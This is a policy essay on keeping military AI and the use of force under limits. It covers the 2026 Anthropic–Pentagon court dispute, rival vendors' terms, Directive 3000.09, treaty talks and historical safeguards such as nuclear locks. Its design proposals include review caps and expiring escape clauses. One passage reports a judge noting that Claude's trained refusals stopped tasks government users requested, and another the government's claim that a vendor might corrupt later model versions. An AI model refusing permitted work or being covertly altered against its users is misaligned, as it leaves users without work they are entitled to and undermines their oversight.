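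American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for military customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work with both prohibitions in place, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

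That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI |
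| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | At 3:47 p.m. Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later Hegseth announces that the company is a supply chain risk and forbids military contractors to do any business with it |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a risk under two laws and notifies the company |
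| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks one designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on the designation before her and on the bans |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

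The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

At the February meeting Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. This threat implied that the government needed Claude, which contradicted his other threat to treat it as too dangerous to use. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here". Lin took these contradictions as evidence that the government wanted to punish a critic.

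The war on Iran began the morning after the deadline. Nobody has shown that the war plan determined the deadline, but the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of a model that its Maven targeting software already relied on.

### Why two courts disagreed

The two designations rest on different laws. The law in Lin's case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that an American company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit this definition, and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

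The appeals court applied a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive acts because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

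The judges also differed on how much control Anthropic has over Claude once the Pentagon installs it. Lin found that the company could not see the military's prompts, alter an installed model or shut it down. Its restrictions were "a purely contractual limit" that it had no technical means to enforce. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation and argued instead that the company might corrupt a later version. Katsas found that risk sufficient, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains each one. Lin had pointed out that the Pentagon tests every version before using it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

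The majority's concern fits refusals trained into a model better than contract terms. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the case Lin describes, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version. A trained refusal can stop a task halfway through, but breaking a contract term has consequences only afterwards, and only if the company finds out.

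The war influenced the appeals court. In April its judges weighed the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks.

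Neither court protected the limits themselves. Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic for lawful reasons, and the appeals court's ruling lets it keep Claude out of its systems. The courts ruled on how severely the government may punish a company that refuses its terms. Government lawyers had conceded that the designation in Lin's case did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary.

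### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). It says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of essential software leaves commanders unsure what will work.

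The argument has force because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A supplier's judgement will also not always favour restraint or the side that most people support. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. People who admire Anthropic's refusal may dislike Musk's, but both depend on a private owner being able to refuse.

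However, a limit that both sides know in advance is different from a veto during an operation, because commanders can plan around a known restriction or buy another product. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond its usage terms. The Pentagon based its claim that Anthropic had done so on a meeting in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. That would have been an escape clause that required the company's approval, and it would have been too slow for an emergency such as an incoming missile.

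The Pentagon's preferred term, "any lawful use", is also a limit, but a loose one. The law of armed conflict does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether a use was lawful.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Late on 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). The terms OpenAI published allow all lawful uses and bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen it by changing a policy later.

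The clause is weaker than Anthropic's because the policy it relies on does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that chooses its own targets could pass the Pentagon's review and comply with the contract. OpenAI's decision to supply its models only through the cloud may have restricted the Pentagon more than the clause did, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach them. In a memo to his staff that the press obtained, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

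Google gave up its limit on AI for weapons without a dispute or a threat from a customer, since a company can revise its own principles whenever it likes. It had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the programme that led to today's targeting software. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its published principles, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI.

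### What the refusal protected

Anthropic kept its commitment despite a large financial incentive to break it. The company told Lin that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But its prohibitions limited only what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and other suppliers soon replaced Anthropic.

Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work in Maven had moved months earlier. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven, said in October that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reason to make the change sound easy. The Korean news site iNews24, citing the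 BBC, reported that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was still using Claude into the autumn because so many systems contained it.

During those months the military kept using Claude during a war, and the company had no way to see whether the Pentagon respected Anthropic's prohibitions. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon broke them.

The refusal also drew public attention to a question that the Pentagon and its suppliers would otherwise have settled in private. Within months, several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI. But legislators had proposed limits before, so the dispute may only have hastened the new bills.

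The refusal may also have reduced the influence of the next company that wants limits. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whichever company made it, and the Pentagon now buys from several companies. It needs only one of them to accept a demand. If four suppliers each had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in 16. Henderson warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

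A limit that binds the customer avoids this problem, because it applies whichever company supplies the model.

### A directive that one official can change

The Pentagon's main limit on itself is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though people often describe it that way.

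- Testing: developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- Bounds: the weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
- Legal review: lawyers must check the weapon against the law of armed conflict.
- Senior review: three top officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships.

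The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have argued that the right amount of judgement differs between weapons and situations, which is reasonable, since a ship's missile defence can't wait for the deliberation possible before a planned strike. But without a definition, outsiders can't tell when the Pentagon has broken the rule. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

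The secretary or deputy secretary can change the directive with one signature. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change, but the committees do not get a vote. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, so in wartime the department that wants the weapon can decide to skip the review. On paper the deputy secretary cannot waive the legal review, but that review depends on lawyers who feel free to object, and Hegseth had replaced the services' top lawyers.

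### The Senate committee's draft

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

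These records would make it easier to tell whether people really controlled an attack, although the Pentagon would hold them.

The committee did not try to ban autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The only use of AI and autonomy it prohibited absolutely is in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a bright-line rule like "no gas". It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to pick nuclear targets. The text is less specific than several rival bills on domestic surveillance, the subject of Anthropic's other prohibition.

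At that stage the provisions were only a committee's text, and they could not bind anyone until the full Senate and the House agreed on a bill and the president signed it. Republicans had accepted wording that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, so the provisions had some support in both parties.

A statute is much sturdier than a directive because a defence secretary can't repeal it. But Congress could amend the rules in any of its annual defence bills. Enforcement is also uncertain, because few people could sue over a breach and the appeals court was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon during a war. The rules could also remain law but lose the people who carry them out. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence stayed open by law while Hegseth removed most of its staff. The draft has the Pentagon's testing office check that autonomous weapons work, but the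 Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The European Union's AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, is no substitute for limits on military AI, even for European armies, because it excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

A treaty is the hardest kind of limit for one official to undo, but also the hardest to obtain. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

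The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. During the conference, the Red Cross warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control over force. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) plainly favours a treaty, but it describes how the draft's wording changed in enough detail to follow step by step.

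1. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. A dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts.
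4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m. both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

The loss of the word "protocol" matters more than the change of verb. Russia itself sponsored the 2019 UN resolution under which a committee was "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. The Geneva text is a small step forward, since the expert group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the decision does not specify that the instrument will ban or restrict anything, and Russia or the United States can block any later attempt to make it binding.

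Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules must now pursue them outside the weapons convention. Governments did this with landmines after the convention produced only a partial limit in 1996, and they negotiated a total ban within about a year. They got a clear rule quickly because the states most opposed to it could not block it. But Russia never joined the ban, and five of its European neighbours have since left it.

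### What the leaders reported from Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

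The two countries have been more precise before. After Xi and President Biden met in November 2024, both governments' published accounts included the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was not binding either, but each side could quote the same point back to the other, whereas after Shenzhen they could describe different agreements. China's phrase covers AI in general and doesn't mention weapons, while an officer could comply with Bessent's by approving a list of targets in bulk.

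An oral understanding may still have some value if, as Schelling argued, both sides can recognise a breach. "No nuclear launch by a machine" might meet that condition, but "humans are always involved" almost certainly does not, because the other side can't observe whether they are.

### Why states at war resist binding terms

Russia had the most immediate reason to refuse a treaty in Geneva, because it would restrict a weapon Russia wants for its war in Ukraine. Ukraine says Russia has been testing drones that choose their own targets. The United States was also at war, with Iran, and was preparing for a possible conflict with China.

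Both might refuse even if neither was using such weapons. Inspectors who counted drones could not detect cheating, because the difference is in the software. A government that expects to obey a treaty therefore has to consider whether its enemy will secretly break it. Democracies may also expect journalists and courts to expose their breaches sooner than a closed government's. They therefore have more to lose from a rule that nobody can verify.

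Even cautious governments have a reason to oppose a broad ban, because air defence interceptors may have only seconds to act. Treaty drafters could exempt defences against uncrewed targets, but they would have to agree on how to define the exemption, and under a consensus rule any state that dislikes the treaty can prolong that argument for years.

After seeing Ukraine's trouble with the landmine ban, a smaller state that fears invasion may decide it is safer never to sign a treaty it can't leave in wartime. That caution is understandable, but if every threatened state does the same, only the countries least likely to need the weapon will accept limits.

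Waiting also makes agreement harder. Governments condemned poison gas before any army had an effective version, but by the time the delegates met in Geneva, both sides in the war in Ukraine had reportedly tested drones that select their own targets.

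## Design features that help a commitment hold

The limits that lasted in earlier wars differed from those that failed in several ways at once. The table compares nine cases on features that might matter, based on theory and history. "Little delay" means that obeying the limit adds little time to an attack.

| Case | Clear line | Breach soon visible | Reciprocity | Little delay | Fits how the force wants to fight | Who could change it | Independent enforcement | Outcome |
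|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas, Europe 1939–45 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Heads of government | No | Held |
| Submarine rule, 1939–41 | Partly | Yes | Weak | No | Not in Germany | Naval commands | No | Germany dropped it in six weeks, the US in hours |
| Promise to spare cities, 1939–40 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in Britain | Political leaders | No | Gone in about a year |
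| Landmine ban, Ukraine | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes | No | Nobody, lawfully, during the war | Protests only | Broken, then "suspended" |
| Limits on bombing homes, Afghanistan 2009–12 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | The commander in Afghanistan | No | Held |
| Civilian-harm limit, Israel 2023 | No | No | No | No | No | Army leaders | No | Raised on the first day |
| Civilian-protection staff, US 2025–26 | No | No | No | No | Disputed | Defence secretary | A law protecting one office | Hollowed out |
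| A person decides each strike, Ukraine | No | No | No | With terminal guidance | So far | Defence ministry | No | Mostly held |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions, 2026 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Company or customer | Courts, in part | The company kept them and lost the work |

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of these features. Six of the columns are roughly yes-or-no, which allows 64 combinations, most of which never occurred. The bans on gas and landmines both draw a clear line, but only the gas ban held. With gas, the enemy also kept the same limit and armies didn't much want the weapon, so nobody can tell from this pair which difference mattered.

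Whether a commitment holds is most closely associated with whether it fits how the force wants to fight. The Afghan limit slowed attacks and the other side did not reciprocate, but it held because the commander thought it would win the war. However, the US Navy abandoned a submarine rule that suited its officers' beliefs. Historians also judge what a force wanted partly from what it did, so the association may be circular.

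Independent enforcement hardly appears in the table, so these cases can't show whether it works. Better evidence comes from nuclear weapons and human rights treaties.

### Bright lines and numbers

A numerical limit lacks the natural stopping point that Schelling saw in "no gas", so it is hard to refuse a commander who asks to raise it from ten expected deaths to twelve, or to refuse the next request. Such limits can also rise in large jumps, as Israel's did within hours.

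Human rights law offers a larger test of bright lines. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 members, lets governments suspend some rights in an emergency but never others, such as the freedom from torture. Neumayer (2013), in *Do governments mean business when they derogate?*, studied government behavior during such suspensions between 1981 and 2008. Autocracies increased their violations of both kinds of right, while democracies showed no significant change in either. The line therefore did little where rulers faced no check at home. It doesn't explain the restraint of democracies either, because they behaved no worse on the rights they were allowed to suspend.

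Bright lines also forbid some acts that would have done more good than harm. An army can't replace proportionality with a list of bans, so it will still need numerical limits. A limit is harder to raise if doing so requires a step that people notice, such as publishing an order with an end date.

In December 2026 the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published a call for a new bright line, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would still allow Ukraine's interceptor drones. Investigators could partly verify compliance, since they were able to read a list of target types in the code of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia. The ban would be weakest for objects with people in them, because an army whose drone hit a truck and killed the driver could say it had targeted only the truck.

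### Locks on the weapon

Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found allied aircraft on runways carrying armed American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpit. At one airfield the only American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Weapons laboratories then developed permissive action links, switches inside a weapon that interrupt its arming circuits until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*.

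The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected to the locks, arguing that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". Officials changed the name from "prescribed action links" to "permissive action links", which sounded less restrictive. The military accepted the locks partly because they let it spread weapons among more bases in a crisis without losing control of them. But in 1974, when two NATO members quarrelled, the defence secretary learned that many of the weapons still had no locks, and finishing the job took about two more years.

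American Minuteman missiles had a coded lock, and the dispute over its code shows how a force can keep a lock but defeat its purpose. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, said that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon told Congress nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

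Blair (2015) answered by citing a 1973 technical manual, which gives all zeros as the normal setting of the switches, and the launch checklist, which has no step for entering anything else. He also cited the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would need a code sent with the launch order.

Blair is probably right that the code was all zeros. He chose the passages, but they are specific and the denial does not account for them. The last document matters more, because a code kept in the same room as the crew can't stop them from launching, whatever its digits are. HuffPost points out that a launch also required a verified order and two officers turning keys.

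The command made the change in 1977 to save money by using fewer crews. That meant letting one officer sleep on duty, and because a sleeping officer could not watch the other, the command needed a real lock. The force had bypassed the lock for years, but adopted it when doing so solved one of its own problems.

No one has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authorization, but that was also true before the weapons had locks, so this record is weak evidence of how much the locks add.

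Targeting software could have a similar lock, so that it would not send coordinates to a weapon until a registered reviewer had approved them. The lock would stop a hurried unit from skipping the review, but it could not detect whether the reviewer had looked at the evidence, and programmers could remove it with an update.

Designers also have to choose what a lock does when communications fail. If it needs a live signal, a jammed drone becomes useless. The American navy left its submarines without such locks for decades, partly because radio contact with them is difficult. If the lock takes approval before the link drops, as terminal guidance does, the drone can still attack, but nobody can cancel the attack once the link is lost.

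### Escape clauses that expire

Three human rights treaties let governments derogate, or formally suspend part of the treaty, during an emergency. They are the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the regional conventions for Europe and the Americas. Under the covenant, a government must proclaim an emergency that threatens the life of the nation and go no further than the situation strictly requires. It must also tell the UN which rights it has suspended, why, and when the suspension ends.

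Britain argued for such a clause in 1947 because treaties, in its view, did not strictly bind states in wartime unless they provided otherwise, so the covenant should set out what a government could do. Ukraine made a related argument when it suspended the landmine ban in 2025.

*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) covers 586 derogations by 33 states. Peru filed 264 of them, largely because its constitution limits an emergency to sixty days and it sent a new notice with each renewal. States derogated in only about a fifth of the cases in which they had an emergency and could do so.

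Stable democracies, and countries whose courts can overrule the government, derogated most often, meaning that they formally suspended some treaty rights during an emergency. They were also more likely to say when the suspension would end. Hafner-Burton and her colleagues think these governments are addressing their own voters and judges. A notice makes voters and judges more patient, but it also lists rights and dates that critics can hold the government to. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain suspended part of the ban on arbitrary detention so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects. Its highest court later ruled the derogation invalid because it covered only foreigners.

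The derogation clause restrained governments least in the conditions most like war, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy it in a law of war. Stable democracies with strong courts seldom kept derogations going for years unless political violence was extreme. The five that did were Britain, Colombia, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela.

*Pandemic Pass?* (2024) examined a more recent emergency and found that 23 states made 92 pandemic derogations from the UN covenant up to June 2021, with an average length of 41 days. States that derogated were less likely than others to impose measures with no time limit, or to violate rights that the covenant protects absolutely. This may only be because law-abiding governments are more likely to derogate formally. The finding also may not carry over to war, where an enemy can gain from a government's restraint.

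Some emergencies have outlasted their legal limits or the wars that prompted them. Egypt's 2014 constitution limits a state of emergency to three months and allows one renewal, which needs a parliamentary supermajority (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi nevertheless renewed the emergency of April 2017 every three months until October 2021. Parliament acted as a rubber stamp, according to Human Rights Watch's *Egypt* (2021). Israel declared an emergency in May 1948 to supply a war that ended within a year, and the emergency was still in force seventy years later (Al-Monitor, 2018).

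The United States tried to keep outdated emergencies from staying in effect by law. In 1973 a Senate committee found four of them, including one from the banking crisis of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. Under a 1976 law, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents keep renewing them. When The Preamble published *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, 48 were still active, including the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The president continued that emergency again in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*.

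The 1976 law also had an outside check, which failed for an unrelated reason. Congress could end an emergency by a vote that the president couldn't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down such votes in all laws, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses, as Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*. Both houses voted to end President Trump's border emergency in 2019 but could not override his veto. House leaders have since blocked votes on ending emergencies altogether, and courts are reluctant to question whether an emergency exists, according to Goitein (2025) in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*.

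An expiry date helps only if an extension needs the agreement of somebody willing to refuse. In the Egyptian and American cases, the person who wanted the powers could easily renew them. A stronger clause for a strike limit would restore the old number automatically after, say, two weeks, unless a body outside the command agreed to an extension. Under that rule, the Israeli army's limit of 20 would have lapsed on 21 October 2023, when the fighting inside Israel was over. The outside body might well have extended it, but would at least have had to consider whether the reason given on 7 October still applied to strikes on junior fighters in their homes.

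Governments can also get around an expiry date by using emergency powers outside a declared emergency. *Permanent Emergency* describes how France moved many of its emergency powers into ordinary law, and the International Law Association has found that states often use such powers without declaring an emergency. In an army, the equivalent would be a new permanent rule of engagement that matches the emergency one.

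### Enough reviewers for the first week

A rule that requires careful review can survive a surge in targets only if the number of reviewers rises too. In the staff calculation for Gaza, the time available to review each target shrank quickly when staffing did not keep up. Armies plan reserves of pilots and ammunition for the opening of a war, and they could do the same for lawyers, image analysts and linguists.

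If an army trained 300 reservists for ten days a year, the training would take 3,000 working days, about as many as 14 full-time staff work in a year. The expense would be a very small part of a modern defence budget.

Staff can also do much of the work of checking targets before the fighting starts, because buildings don't move. American forces had about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours. The 16 civilian-harm specialists whom Central Command had asked to keep could have done that in four working days, while the one person left on the team would have needed about three months.

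Reserves alone don't stop a commander from outrunning them, so the rule needs a cap:

strikes per day ≤ reviewers on duty × checks each reviewer can do in a day.

The cap ties the number of permitted strikes to the size of the review team. A defence secretary who cut the team from 16 people to one would also cut permitted strikes by 94 per cent, and commanders would complain immediately. Under the present arrangement, the harm from such a cut shows up much later, if anyone looks. Air traffic managers already match traffic to staffing, and hold or cancel flights when they are short of controllers.

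No army in the table capped its strikes at the number its reviewers could check, so this design has no wartime record. A commander who can't exceed the cap will try to shorten each check or lengthen each shift. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) notes that fatigue and overload slow drone crews down and cause errors. The same probably applies to people reading target files, so longer shifts are a poor way to raise the cap.

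Better software may also let reviewers check each target in less time without missing more errors. To find out, supervisors could plant files with known errors in the queue and record how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with images of fake weapons. An army could allow shorter checks as long as the catch rate did not fall.

### Keeping the decision away from the pressure

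Requiring a higher commander's approval to loosen a limit can do little to protect it, as when General Austin approved every request. Moving a decision up the hierarchy doesn't always move it away from the pressure, because the people at the top are often the ones in a hurry. In October 2023 Israel's prime minister wanted more targets, and in 2025 American commanders asked to keep more protection staff than their defence secretary allowed.

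The decision has to go to someone whose career doesn't depend on the campaign, such as a military lawyer with a fixed term, a judge or a legislative committee. Courts sometimes refuse governments in wartime. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from using emergency authority to seize the country's steel mills. But that case concerned property at home, and judges are much less willing to interfere in the conduct of a war, as Anthropic found in the Washington appeals court.

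An outside body also needs to know what it is ruling on. A log would record each loosened limit with its date, author, reason and expiry, and software could send a copy directly to an inspector outside the unit's control. The notices that governments file when they derogate from treaties serve the same purpose, and seem to work best when someone in their own country reads them.

The Pentagon has 30 days to tell Congress about a change to its directive on autonomous weapons. In the Iran war, the target list reached 13,000 within a month, so Congress could learn of a looser rule after the military had applied it to most of those targets. A two-day deadline would be more useful.

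These features have drawbacks. A remote official knows less about the target than the officer making the request, and some targets will escape while the officer waits for an answer. Logs can leak, and officers who expect an inquiry may write their entries with it in mind. Logs also fail when nobody acts on them, as with the 2019 note about the school at Minab. Setting a publication date before the findings are known would make it harder to withhold a report, as the Pentagon did after that strike.

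### Making the limit part of how the force fights

All of these devices work against what commanders want at the moment of decision. It would be better if commanders wanted the restraint themselves, as McChrystal did in Afghanistan.

Training can help a commitment hold. The ethics sessions in Iraq may have reduced misconduct, though the study had no comparison group. Armies could go further and teach refusal as a skill. An exercise might include several targets that officers should reject, and examiners could mark those decisions as well as hits. Officers would then practise saying no before lives depended on it, and promotion boards would have a record of their judgement.

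Equipment may do more than teaching to help a commitment hold. Terminal guidance, for example, made Ukraine's promise of human control much easier to keep. An army that wants a limit to last can look for a weapon that makes the limit convenient to follow, and buy it early.

Doctrine takes years to change but can revert more quickly, as it did in Afghanistan by 2017. Training can also teach the wrong reflex, as it did with Patriot crews in 2003. A limit that depends only on belief will last only while commanders who believe in it remain in charge.

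### One rule, drafted twice

Suppose an army uses software to find targets and wants a person to approve every strike. Here is a weak draft:

"Commanders shall ensure appropriate human judgement over every strike. Where feasible, a trained officer shall review each target before approval."

And a stronger one:

1. A named reviewer must approve each target after examining evidence other than the software's recommendation, and must record a reason.
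2. The targeting system will not release coordinates without that approval.
3. Nobody may approve more than 24 targets a day, which allows 20 minutes for each in an eight-hour shift.
4. The army keeps 20 trained reviewers in reserve, ready to start work within two days.
5. The chief of staff may lift the cap for seven days, and must report this to the legislature within two. Only a panel outside the command can extend it.
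6. Weapons that are firing, or about to fire, are exempt from the cap.

In peacetime the army has five reviewers and 60 targets a day, so each target gets 40 minutes. War raises the number of targets to 600 a day. Assume that 5 per cent of the targets are mistakes, and that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes with 40 minutes per target, 70 per cent with 20 minutes and 20 per cent with four. These rates are invented for the example.

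| Over 30 days | Targets reviewed | Minutes for each | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 1,800 | 40 | 18 |
| Weak draft | 18,000 | 4 | 720 |
| Strong draft | 17,040 | 20 | 256 |
| Strong draft, cap lifted until the reserves arrive | 18,000 | 4, then 20 | 300 |

Under the weak draft, a tenfold rise in targets produces forty times as many mistakes, even though nobody breaks the rule. With five reviewers, four minutes per target is feasible.

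Under the strong draft, the army gives up only 5 per cent of the month's targets, but all of them fall in the first two days, when commanders will be most impatient. It reviews 120 targets on each of those days instead of 600. The army can avoid most of that loss by reviewing targets in peacetime, when five reviewers have spare capacity. They could clear the missing 960 targets in 16 days if those targets were fixed sites already on file.

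The last row of the table shows that the clause providing reserves matters most. Even if the chief of staff lifts the cap in the first hour, the army makes far fewer mistakes than under the weak draft, because the reserves still arrive. Without reserves, the cap would hold the army to 120 targets a day for the whole war, which generals would not tolerate for long.

The strong draft's advantage depends entirely on reviewers catching more mistakes when they have more time. If they caught half the mistakes however long they looked, the weak draft would lead to 450 mistaken strikes and the strong one to 426, a difference hardly worth the trouble. There is little evidence on whether more time helps. An army could settle the question cheaply before hiring anyone by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch more of them when given longer.

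### Do strict rules lose wars, or get ignored?

Keeping a strict rule can mean giving up a major military advantage. The United States could not have fought its submarine campaign against Japan if it had obeyed the 1930 treaty, and Hamas's leaders escaped in 2003 because Israel used a smaller bomb. Anyone who proposes a limit should admit that it will sometimes protect the enemy.

But most of the limits discussed here forbid much less than that. The tighter rules in Afghanistan did not clearly increase total American losses, although they probably led to some deaths in particular fights. Checking a fixed building against a recent photograph would have hindered the American campaign in Iran very little, and bombing a school gained it nothing. Strict rules do the least military harm where targets can wait, and these are also the targets that staff can check properly. Where seconds count, as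 in air defence, a looser rule is sensible.

The evidence is better for the complaint that strict rules get ignored. Governments often break their own budget limits, and most states that faced an emergency either did not suspend rights or did so without using the clause written for that purpose. Ukraine laid mines despite a treaty banning them, which it could not lawfully leave. When a rule has no way out, governments may break it secretly, without setting a date for the breach to end.

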